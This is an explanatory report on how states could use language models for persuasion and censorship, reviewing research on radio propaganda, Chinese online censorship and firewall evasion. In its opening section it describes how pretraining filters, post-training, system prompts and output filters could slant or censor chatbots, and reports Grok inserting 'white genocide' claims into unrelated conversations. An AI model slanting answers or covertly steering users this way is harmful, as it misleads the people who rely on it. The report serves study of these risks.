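# What states could gain in persuasion and censorship by controlling language models

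## What can a state control in a language model, and how is power over opinion measured?

A language model is a program that produces text after training on large amounts of text. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, is a language model that people converse with. People use chatbots to look things up, to draft and translate, and sometimes to talk about politics. Newspapers, broadcasters and search engines have long done part of this work, and governments have long tried to control all three. A government that could control chatbots' answers might gain the same advantages, or larger ones. How much it would gain depends on which parts of the system it can control and how much that control changes people's beliefs and actions.

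### How an answer comes about

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) explains that most of the text comes from the internet. Before using it, developers remove duplicates, personal data and poor or unsafe pages with keyword counts, lists of blocked sites and trained classifiers. A government could order them to use the same tools on political material. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, examine how a censor could use each of the methods that developers rely on to make models behave as intended. They rate control of the pretraining text as the deepest and most expensive kind. A model cannot describe an event that its pretraining text left out, unless later training or the conversation supplies the facts. But a large change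 to the text means retraining the model from scratch, which few organisations can afford.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers and what it declines. Developers write example answers for it to imitate, ask raters which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred kind, or draft a set of principles and train it to follow them. Whoever writes the examples, picks the raters or drafts the principles strongly influences how the model handles disputed questions. None of these methods requires particular content. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes an Arabic-English set of example answers and preference judgments based on Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. A ministry could commission a set based on its own doctrine. Post-training costs much less than pretraining, and its results stay in the model's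 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). But it is shallower than pretraining. Ball and Hackemann point out that further training can undo it and that users can sometimes get round it with carefully worded requests.

Other controls act while the chatbot is running. The operator gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Changing these costs almost nothing and takes effect at once. In May 2025 Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Ball and Hackemann attribute the shifts in Grok's behaviour to changes in its system prompt. No state was behind them, but a state with authority over a developer could have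 the prompt changed in the same way. The episode also shows that crude instructions have a weakness, because users notice their effects.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and base the reply partly on the pages they find. A government could influence these replies by changing which pages exist and which of them a search engine lists or ranks highly. Finally, a separate filter may check the question or the finished answer and block it. Journalists at the Financial Times, whose report Ball and Hackemann cite, saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, in which a model openly declines to help. The model was evidently able to write the criticism, and a later step in the system removed it.

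Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, note that a filter in the provider's own service affects only that service, whereas a restriction in the model's weights is present in every copy. This difference matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that others can run and alter them. It is hard to tell from outside whether a restriction is in the service or the weights, and the experiments of Liu and colleagues cannot distinguish the two.

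### Three routes of influence

A state can control a language model most directly by regulating its developer. It can pass laws, withhold licences or close its market, and China's rules for AI services already set political limits on what models may produce. Regulation can in principle reach every stage from pretraining to the final filter, but the state sets its limits in broad terms and the firm has to turn them into working rules. Liu and colleagues expect firms to block too much because they fear punishment for blocking too little. A state's legal authority mostly ends at its border, but Ball and Hackemann suggest that developers who want access to a large market may apply its restrictions to all their users to avoid the cost of separate versions. They infer this from firms' incentives. Their precedent is Google's past concessions on search results to enter China, which show a firm complying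 with a market's rules but not applying them elsewhere.

A government can also influence models without any authority over their developers, by shaping the text that the models learn from or search. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, present evidence that control of the media already has this effect. This can happen even if the government does not intend to influence AI. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives the example of Russian law on what the state calls LGBT propaganda. The law suppresses other views, so Russian web text on the subject leans towards the official one, and a model trained on that text learns the imbalance. TildeOpen's developers filtered their Russian data for this reason, and they knew of no earlier language model whose developers had done so. A government that shapes text in this way can make some answers more likely,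 but it cannot dictate any of them. New text affects pretraining only when a developer next trains a model, whereas text that a chatbot finds by web search can affect an answer the same day.

The remaining route is to use a model in an influence operation. This is an organised attempt, usually with a hidden sponsor, to change opinion or behaviour in a target population. The operators might have the model write posts and articles, or hold conversations through false accounts. They need no power over any developer, and if a provider's safeguards get in the way, they can retrain an open-weight model instead. But they must find people and get their attention, whereas a developer under state orders already has users who come with questions.

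### Persuasion and censorship

Persuasion changes what people believe or do, while censorship changes what they can easily find out, and a chatbot could be used for either. It may persuade through slant, a consistent tendency to favour one government, party or view. Refusals keep information back, as do deflections, which are answers that withhold the help asked for without openly declining. A single reply can both persuade and censor, such as a fluent account of a protest that omits the shootings.

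Refusals alone are poor evidence of political control because, as Ball and Hackemann stress, developers block bomb-making instructions and historical facts by the same technical means. Researchers have to look at which requests a model declines and compare them with similar requests on other subjects.

Liu and colleagues also describe how censorship by chatbot differs from the deletion of posts on social media. A platform removes particular posts, while a restriction on a model applies to every request it covers. Outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who made the request sees a refusal. Restrictions on a model can also cover tasks that platform moderators never touched, such as drafting a leaflet, translating an appeal or planning a meeting.

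Changing beliefs is only one way for a state to gain, and an experiment that measures only opinions would miss most of the others. Even if everyone in a city dislikes the government and no chatbot ever changes anyone's mind, the government is safer if citizens find it harder to organise. Researchers use the term "collective-action potential" for how far a text or request could help people organise, as distinct from stating an opinion. Liu and colleagues draw on earlier work on China, which found that censors suppressed material with this potential but left up a good deal of harsh criticism. Some criticism is useful to rulers because they can learn from it about failing policies and local grievances. A record of what citizens ask a chatbot could also be useful to a government that can demand it, though this effect has not been measured. A state can also gain from friction, which is censorship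 that makes information harder to reach without making it unreachable.

### Reception and acceptance

Much of the research on persuasion starts from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In Zaller's model, a person must first receive a message, which means encountering and understanding it, and then accept it. Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* quotes the axioms behind these two steps. The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People resist messages that conflict with their leanings, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. People who follow politics closely therefore receive most of the messages but are also well equipped to reject them. Those who ignore politics might accept more of what they receive, but they receive few messages.

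A message's effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people who receive it multiplied by the average change among them, so even a strong message does little if few people receive it. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot for a dollar. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If each of these conversations raised support for a policy by five percentage points, the lasting effect the researchers assumed, support among everyone who saw the advertisement would rise by about 0.04 points.

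Zaller's model also holds that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind, and that recent ones come most easily. A survey taken minutes after a conversation may therefore measure an effect near its peak. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) still thought the core of the model sound but said the book had overemphasised opinions that elites can shape. Zaller pointed to newer research on partisans who adopted their leaders' positions in surveys but gave those positions little weight when choosing candidates. A change in survey answers is thus weaker evidence of power than a change in behaviour.

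### The persuasion rate

Studies of persuasion differ in how many people the message reached and in how many already agreed with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, put them on a more equal footing with the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, among those not already convinced, whom it changes:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the treatment group, which the sender targets with the message, and C is the control group. The share of each group that does what the sender wants is yT or yC, and the share that the message reaches is eT or eC. The share that would do it without the message is y0. Researchers often cannot observe y0, so they use yC instead.

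Take two invented towns of 1,000 adults, alike except that the government campaigns for a new law in one of them. The campaign reaches 200 people there and nobody in the other town. Afterwards 620 people support the law in the first town and 600 in the second. So yT is 0.62, yC and y0 are 0.60, eT is 0.20 and eC is 0, and

f = 100 × 0.02/0.20 × 1/0.40 = 25 percent.

A head count gives the same result. Of the 200 people reached, 120 would have supported the law anyway. The campaign convinced 20 of the remaining 80.

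The same data yield two other figures. Support in the whole town rose by two percentage points, which is the effect of being assigned the treatment. If the campaign had no effect on the 800 people it missed, the entire change took place among the 200 it reached, so the effect of receiving the treatment is ten points. That assumption is doubtful where neighbours talk to each other. Both figures are equally valid, and a government can use the effect of assignment to judge what the campaign achieved, including its reach, and the effect of receipt to judge how well the message worked on the people who received it. In the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect of receipt was twice the effect of assignment.

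DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate varies with the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and the audience's prior beliefs. Where they did not know how many people a message had reached, they assumed it reached everyone, so the rates they report for those messages are lower bounds.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, raise a more basic problem. The first fraction in the formula describes only the people whose exposure the campaign changed, while 1 − y0 describes the whole population. If the people reached differ from the rest, the result need not be the persuasion rate of any actual group, and it can even exceed 100 percent. In the invented town, the campaign tested its message on only 80 of the 400 unconvinced people and persuaded 20. If none of the other 320 would have been persuaded, the rate for the town is 20 out of 400, or 5 percent.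 If all of them would have been, it is 340 out of 400, or 85 percent. Jun and Lee assume that the message drives no supporters away, and prove that even then, data of this kind cannot narrow such a range without further assumptions. Predicting what a state could achieve by showing its message to everybody therefore requires guessing how people whom no study has reached would respond.

### Units of effect

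Percentage points suit outcomes with two values, such as voting for a proposal or not. A rise from 60 to 62 percent is two percentage points. Many experiments instead measure how strongly people agree with a statement and report the average change on a scale. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a chatbot moved support by nearly four points on a hundred-point scale. Everyone may have moved about four points, or one person in ten may have moved about forty, so we can't infer that four people in a hundred changed sides.

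To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve and the line between support and opposition runs through the middle, a shift of 0.1 SD moves about four people in a hundred across it. If the line is two SD from the average, the same shift moves fewer than one. An effect in SD therefore doesn't convert to a fixed number of people changing sides. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, which was about half a point on their five-point scale. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shift was 21 percentage points, compared with the 14 that the bell-curve rule would have predicted.

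## How much did propaganda change minds before AI?

Researchers have measured what some governments gained from controlling radio and television. The main difficulty is that people choose what they listen to. If a station's listeners support the government, the station may have persuaded them, or they may have tuned in because they already supported it. The best studies therefore compare places that could receive a broadcast with similar places where something unrelated to politics, such as a hill, blocked the signal. Most of these studies count votes or crimes rather than survey answers.

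### German radio under two governments

In Germany, the same radio stations supported the Weimar government and then, within a few years, the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) reports that the stations carried music, lectures and sport but almost no politics until 1929. The elected Weimar government then began to broadcast political news and speeches in its own favour, and gave the Nazis hardly any airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. In the five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

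Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal in more than 900 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They checked that a stronger signal went with more paid radio subscriptions. Broadcasters put their transmitters near big cities, where people voted differently for other reasons, so the researchers compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, occupations, religion, unemployment and the vote in 1924, when few households had a radio.

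The relation between radio reception and the Nazi vote changed as the content of broadcasts changed. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, there was no significant relation. In 1930 the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good, and in March 1933 it grew faster there. If districts with good reception had disliked the Nazis for some reason other than radio, they should have done so in all three years. The effect changed direction in the same way when the researchers used the signal strength of a single year throughout, so new transmitters cannot account for the change.

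In districts where the predicted share of households with a radio subscription was 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazis' gain in vote share was 1.8 points smaller in 1930 and one point larger in 1933. From this, Adena and colleagues estimate that the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in 1930 without radio, instead of 18.2 percent. They also estimate that if radio broadcasts had stopped in January 1933, the Nazis would have won 41.0 percent in March instead of 43.9. Both estimates extrapolate from differences between districts to a country with no radio, where newspapers and rallies might have taken its place. The second also can't separate the effect of favourable coverage starting from the effect of hostile coverage ending, because both happened at the same time.

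Assuming four voters listened to each subscribed radio set, the persuasion rate was 36.8 percent for the Weimar government's 1930 message not to vote for extremist parties, and 9.8 percent for the Nazis' 1933 message to vote for them. These rates are hard to compare because each counts only people who were not already convinced. For the government's message, those were the minority of voters who would otherwise have chosen an extremist party, while for the Nazis' message they were everyone who would not otherwise have voted Nazi. The same number of changed votes therefore gives a much higher rate for the government. Voters could also follow the government's message by staying at home. The Nazis had only five weeks for their campaign, which they aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

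*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) examines Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it. The paper compares areas with and without the signal and finds that NTV lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Adena and colleagues cite a persuasion rate of 65 percent for NTV's message against the government party. This rate, too, is high partly because it counts only people who would otherwise have voted for that party.

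Russians without NTV could still watch national television, but only channels that favoured the government. So the 8.9 points also roughly measure what the government gained where it faced no independent national channel. The gain may not be the same elsewhere, because the government's party was only a few months old and most voters probably felt little loyalty to it.

### Speeches and advertisements

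The view that propaganda does little also grew out of concern about Nazi propaganda. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee who had seen Hitler's apparent influence, surveyed voters in Ohio during the 1940 American presidential campaign. He had feared that campaigns could manipulate the public at will, but found that this one mostly activated leanings people already had. Later studies agreed, and the "minimal effects" view dominated research for decades. Selb and Munzert (2018) recount this history in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* and then re-examine Hitler's influence.

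Selb and Munzert collected records of 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million, counting people each time they came. The party sent him to populous places and, from 1932, when he began to travel by aeroplane, to places near an airfield. To account for this, Selb and Munzert matched each county within ten kilometres of an appearance with a county that Hitler had been about equally likely to visit but did not, and then compared how the vote had changed in the two since the previous election. They excluded counties just outside the ten kilometres from the matches, because people there might have travelled to the rally or heard about it from neighbours.

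Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. The estimate for July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest advance, was negative. In 1930 his visits lowered turnout by 2.4 points without changing the Nazi vote. Selb and Munzert connect the lower turnout with Nazi violence, which may have kept opponents at home.

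Hitler's campaign visits did raise his vote in the presidential run-off of April 1932, though by far too little to change the result. Hindenburg, the incumbent, had limited the campaign to six days by decree and hardly campaigned himself, while Hitler flew to 21 rallies across the country.

This method cannot detect an effect that was equal across the whole country, such as one from newspapers. Selb and Munzert think such an effect was unlikely before 1933, because most public media were hostile to Hitler and the party's own national paper sold few copies. They also measure only what a visit added to everything else the party was doing, which may have been little because local Nazis were already campaigning hard.

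Rallies and radio probably had different audiences too. Many people at a Hitler rally must have come because they already liked him or were at least curious. People bought radios mainly for sport, entertainment and culture, as Adena and colleagues note, and heard political broadcasts in between. So radio could reach people who were not looking for a political message.

Experiments in American elections have found that political advertising has very small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small*, ran 59 randomised experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, showing 49 advertisements to 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was similar for attacks and praise, early and late in the campaign, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents,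 so the small average was not the result of large effects cancelling each other out.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments in which real campaigns contacted some voters and not others. Their best estimate of the effect of contact on which candidate people chose in a general election is zero. Contact months before the vote sometimes changed opinions when the researchers measured them immediately, but the change faded before election day.

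Each of these experiments measures the effect of adding a little persuasion to a contest where both sides have been campaigning for months and most voters know which party they prefer. They are a reasonable guide to what a foreign government could gain by slipping messages into such a contest, as Russia tried to do through social media accounts in 2016. They are a much weaker guide to what a government could gain by deciding what every channel broadcasts. An advertisement can have almost no effect because the other side's advertisements have already reached the same viewers, whereas a government with a monopoly faces no opposing messages.

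### Sympathetic and hostile audiences

German election results no longer showed what people thought after 1933, so Adena and colleagues measured the effect of antisemitic broadcasts by counting antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, which resulted mostly from denunciations by other Germans. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. The average city had about 12 deportations and fewer than two letters, so these percentages represent small numbers per city.

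The results differed sharply between cities. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German cities murdered their Jewish neighbours, and Adena and colleagues took these pogroms as a sign of long-standing local antisemitism. In cities with a medieval pogrom, radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no pogrom, the same increase in signal strength went with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters.

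Adena and colleagues explain these results by what listeners already believed. People who shared the prejudice found the broadcasts plausible, while people who knew the claims were false learned that the regime was lying to them. The second group may have trusted the regime less in other matters, and some may have become readier to hide Jews. The fall in denunciations also helps to distinguish persuasion from permission, because if the broadcasts had only told people that they could denounce a neighbour without punishment, denunciations would have had no reason to fall anywhere.

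The evidence for this backfire is thinner than the evidence for the average effect. A massacre six centuries earlier is a remote measure of what people in a city thought in 1937, and cities with and without one may have differed in other ways. Adena and colleagues also used a more recent measure, the 1924 vote for a far-right party. Radio typically had no effect in the quarter of places where that vote was lowest. The two results are compatible, because a place with a low far-right vote was not necessarily free of antisemitism. But it is safer to conclude that propaganda fails with a hostile audience than that it regularly makes that audience more hostile.

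Russian television had a similarly divided effect in Ukraine, where its signal crossed the border and reached some communities but not others. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared these communities in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*. They estimate that the broadcasts substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates in the 2014 elections, held after Russia annexed Crimea. The effect was largest among voters who already leaned strongly towards Russia. Among strongly pro-Western voters, the broadcasts were less effective and to some extent backfired.

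Viewers in these areas could also watch Ukrainian channels, and the slant of the Russian ones was obvious, but the Russian broadcasts still swayed a sympathetic audience. They probably left Ukrainians more divided than before, which may itself benefit a foreign government that wants a divided neighbour. The same result would harm a government trying to unite its own population behind it.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

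Hutu extremists in Rwanda founded the radio station Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM). During the genocide of April to July 1994, it called on Hutus to kill members of the Tutsi minority, at least 500,000 of whom died. Popular accounts often treat the station as a main cause of the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure how much it contributed.

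Rwanda is so hilly that one village may have had a clear line to a transmitter while a ridge blocked the signal to the next. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages the signal reached. He compared villages within the same commune (a small administrative district), adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and 432,000 for violence by other civilians.

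Villages with one standard deviation more RTLM radio coverage had 12 to 13 percent more participants in the genocide. Coverage by the less extreme state station, Radio Rwanda, had no such effect, so radio access alone does not explain the result. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 10 percent of all participation, or some 51,000 people, and 29 percent of participation in militia violence. About three-quarters of the effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages, where militias recruited people who might never have heard the station.

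Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, doubts the popular account that radio drove the genocide. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85 percent of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them face to face. The timing also casts doubt on radio's role, because most of the killing took place in April, but the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. The evidence on timing is patchy, however, because Straus had transcripts of only 34 broadcasts, four of them from the first month.

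The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If RTLM caused 10 percent of participation, most perpetrators would truthfully say that radio had not led them to kill. Straus accepts that the broadcasts spurred on some of the most violent men and showed people who was in power. These men could then recruit others in person, which is how Yanagizawa-Drott explains the effect on neighbouring villages. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) adds that such an estimate cannot refute Straus's main point, that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence.

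*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning 2018) objects that a map of reception does not show who was listening. According to the 1991 census, 34 percent of households owned a radio, but in Yanagizawa-Drott's data only about 20 percent of people had reception. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and in other people's houses, and many worked on hillsides where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard.

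If listening varied less between villages than reception did, the study would normally underestimate the station's effect. It would overestimate the effect only if the errors in the map were connected with violence. Danning thinks such errors are possible because the terrain affected both the signal and where people built their houses.

Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict how many people took part in each village. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, Danning reports that the predictions were almost as good without it. This is a reason for caution about the 10 percent, but it doesn't show that the effect was zero. The number of prosecutions varied between villages for many reasons, so a factor that caused a tenth of them could still do little to improve the predictions.

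Even if the estimate is right, it does not measure how many people came to hate Tutsis because of the radio. RTLM also told its listeners that the government wanted them to kill, that nobody would punish them, and that Hutus who refused were accomplices of the enemy. A listener might act on this information without believing anything else he had heard.

### Obedience without belief

Propaganda can also serve a government even when nobody believes it. Political scientist Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) describes how official slogans in Syria under Hafez al-Assad credited him with absurd accomplishments, such as being the country's "premier pharmacist". Syrians did not believe this, but the government required them to act in public as if they did. Each person who repeated a slogan showed everyone else that the state could make people say ridiculous things. Citizens who privately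 despised the government also could not tell how many others did, which made it harder to organise against it.

Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) gives a related explanation for dull, heavy-handed propaganda. Filling every newspaper, classroom and television channel with official doctrine takes money and organisation, and a weak government could not keep it up. People who see it can therefore infer that the government is strong enough to suppress a revolt, even if they learn nothing good about its policies. In a survey of Chinese students, Huang found that those with more exposure to state propaganda were not more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to think it could keep control and less willing to take part in dissent.

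A survey of this kind cannot establish that propaganda caused the difference. Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) provides better evidence from experiments in China, in which crude propaganda lowered people's opinion of the government but still made them less willing to protest. A government that relies on it may discourage protest now but create resentment that could hurt it later, if it ever looks weak.

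*How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022) disputes the view that propaganda in authoritarian countries is generally unpersuasive. Mattingly and Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China real nationalist videos from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and news programmes. The videos made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreign countries, and the hostility lasted for up to a week. But they did not improve viewers' opinion of the government's performance or change their stated willingness to protest.

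These findings fit together if hard propaganda discourages opposition by showing strength, while soft propaganda stirs feelings that many viewers already have, in a form they might watch for pleasure. Neither kind made people in these experiments think better of their government.

The difference matters for chatbots because the display that Wedeen describes requires people to see others complying, or at least to know that everyone gets the same message. Conversations with a chatbot are normally private, so a stock official answer might remind the user how far the state's control extends, but it can't show how the neighbours behave. Chatbots therefore seem better suited to soft propaganda than to public ritual, though this is an inference from older media.

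### How limited are the effects?

"Limited effects" describes American general elections and Hitler's rallies well, but it only partly fits German radio and does not fit Russia in 1999. The cases differ in how firmly people had made up their minds. The Nazi vote had risen from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930, so many of the people the Weimar government was trying to dissuade were new supporters. Kalla and Broockman likewise found more persuasion in American primaries and referendums, where voters cannot simply follow their party. A government can therefore expect to gain more from propaganda on an obscure or new question than on one people have argued about for years.

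These broadcasts also qualify the rule that propaganda works only on people who already agree. Radio in 1930 turned some voters away from extremist parties, and NTV turned some away from the government. Those voters evidently had only weak leanings.

Rival sources seem to weaken propaganda without making it useless. In Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott found that full radio coverage had about half the effect where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. He suggests that people who could read had access to newspapers, at least 30 of which were independent of the governing parties. But schooling may also have made people more critical, or come with other advantages that the study could not measure. In Germany in 1930, radio changed votes even though the press was free and varied.

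The effect of a total monopoly is harder to measure. All the broadcasting studies compare places that had a signal with places that didn't, and when every source carries the same message everywhere, there is no comparison group. The large effect of a single independent channel in Russia suggests that a monopoly helps a government a good deal, but that evidence comes from one election.

Trust in the source is the condition with the weakest evidence, because it rarely varies on its own. Rwandans regarded RTLM as a credible source of news and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda, and only RTLM increased the violence. But RTLM was also far more extreme, so its content could explain the difference equally well. RTLM also mixed politics with music, gossip and phone-in programmes, which made it popular and helped it reach people. Distrust can reverse a message's effect. Danning reviews a study of Croatian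 villages within range of Serbian radio, more than a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs. Villages with better reception gave more support to extreme Croatian nationalist parties, which were hostile to Serbs.

A limited effect can still have large consequences. Adena and colleagues estimate that radio reduced the Nazi vote by 4.1 points in 1930. Those points would have brought the Nazis to within about two points of the Social Democrats, the largest party, and strengthened their claim to the chancellorship more than two years before Hitler became chancellor. In Rwanda, a tenth of the participants in the genocide was about 51,000 people. Whether a few percentage points matter depends on how close the contest is and on what the people who change their minds do next.

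## How does censorship work when people can get around it?

People in China can get around the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites, by using a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes their traffic through a computer abroad. Yet *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017) cites surveys in which only about 3 to 5 percent of city-dwellers in China reported using one. About as many regular Twitter users were posting from mainland China as from Hong Kong, where Twitter was freely available, although the mainland had around a hundred times as many people online.

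### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts, a political scientist, sorts China's censorship methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening or punishing people for what they write. The government has imprisoned or reprimanded many journalists, activists and social media users with large followings, but it seldom punishes ordinary users. Roberts told Sarah Chen in the interview *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020) that fear deters only people who know what they must not say, so the government has to draw attention to what it wants to hide.

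The standard example of friction is the firewall, which people can get past by spending time or money. Deleting posts, slowing down websites and reordering search results work the same way. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people have trouble finding what matters. For example, during major political meetings, officials tell Chinese newspapers to coordinate their articles, which crowds out other views.

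A small obstacle stops most people from getting around censorship because they expect to gain little by doing so. In surveys, many people who knew that China's firewall could be bypassed but didn't bypass it said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear. They also had good domestic substitutes, such as Renren for Facebook and Sina Weibo for Twitter. The people who do cross the firewall tend to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics. Roberts therefore compares this friction to a regressive tax, which falls hardest on those least able to pay.

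Friction also works because people often don't notice it. In one survey, only half of urban internet users in China knew that the firewall existed. Users don't see the posts that censors have deleted from their feeds, and they can't easily tell whether a page is loading slowly because of censorship or a technical fault. Hiding censorship in this way protects the government from resentment. In Roberts's experiments, people who ran into censorship were less likely to support it afterwards.

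### What the censors remove and add

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether Chinese censors mainly remove criticism of the government, as many researchers had assumed, or posts with collective-action potential. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could read them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game.

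Censors concentrated on bursts of discussion about events that had brought people together or might do so. Harsh criticism of the state did not make a post more likely to be removed. According to Lantern, which develops software for evading censorship, censors removed about 80 percent of posts about such events, whether the posts attacked the government or supported it, compared with about 10 percent of posts on other topics. King told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that they might delete even supportive posts because someone who can gather a crowd for the government might one day gather one against it.

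An event did not have to be political for censors to suppress discussion of it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodine protected people from radiation led to a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Harvard Magazine reports that censors heavily suppressed discussion of it. Only pornography and criticism of the censors were heavily censored regardless of how many people were discussing them.

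Many websites hold posts for review before anyone can read them, so a study of published posts misses some of the censorship. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), the researchers therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 websites. Some were about current protests, such as one by villagers whose farmland officials had taken for a golf course. Others were about government policies and scandals. For each event, half the posts supported the government and half criticised it, and the researchers assigned them to accounts at random. Censors blocked or removed posts about the protests and similar events 20 to 40 percentage points more often than posts about policies and scandals. Whether a post supported the government made no detectable difference.

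King and colleagues also built a social media site inside China and asked the software company how to keep it within the rules. The company advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Automatic filters were common but crude. They held back 40 percent of the posts in the experiment, mostly by matching keywords, and, if anything, caught slightly more posts that favoured the government than posts that opposed it. Human censors then corrected the mistakes. Chinese users can often fool a keyword filter with wordplay, such as writing "river crab" for "harmony", an official slogan that sounds similar in Chinese, but a human reader understands what they mean.

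The line between criticism and organising is less sharp than these results suggest. King and colleagues counted news about anyone who had organised protests as a collective-action event, including posts about a new album by Ai Weiwei. A government that silences discussion of organisers will also silence a good deal of dissent. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites research concluding that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two findings may differ partly because newspapers can face stricter rules than people posting online. King and colleagues' data are also from 2011 and 2013, and Roberts notes that punishment for speech has increased under Xi Jinping.

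The Chinese government adds posts as well as removing them. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in a 2017 study that government workers write about 448 million posts a year under false names, concentrated around crises. The posts cheer for the government and don't argue with its critics, so they seem meant to change the subject, whereas most of the propaganda on German or Rwandan radio was meant to persuade. The estimate doesn't show how many readers the posts distracted.

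### Eighteen months of free access

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether removing friction is enough to get people to read what the government hides. According to their working paper (Chen and Yang, 2018), they recruited 1,807 undergraduates in Beijing in November 2015, most of them at one of China's best and most liberal universities. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to get past the firewall and randomly offered two-thirds of the rest 18 months' free use of a fast one, which normally cost 25 dollars a month.

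They also randomly chose two-thirds of the students to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news. Some students received access alone, some encouragement alone, some both and some neither. The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about blocked news sites. Over the next two months, the students could take four short quizzes and earn $2.50 for each one they answered correctly. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

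Chen and Yang logged visits to foreign websites by everyone who activated the tool. They surveyed all the students at the start, after six months and after 18 months. About three-quarters completed the final survey, and drop-out rates did not differ between the groups.

Free access alone had very little effect. Only 53 percent of the students who received it activated the tool, despite six reminders, whereas 86 percent of those who won a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news.

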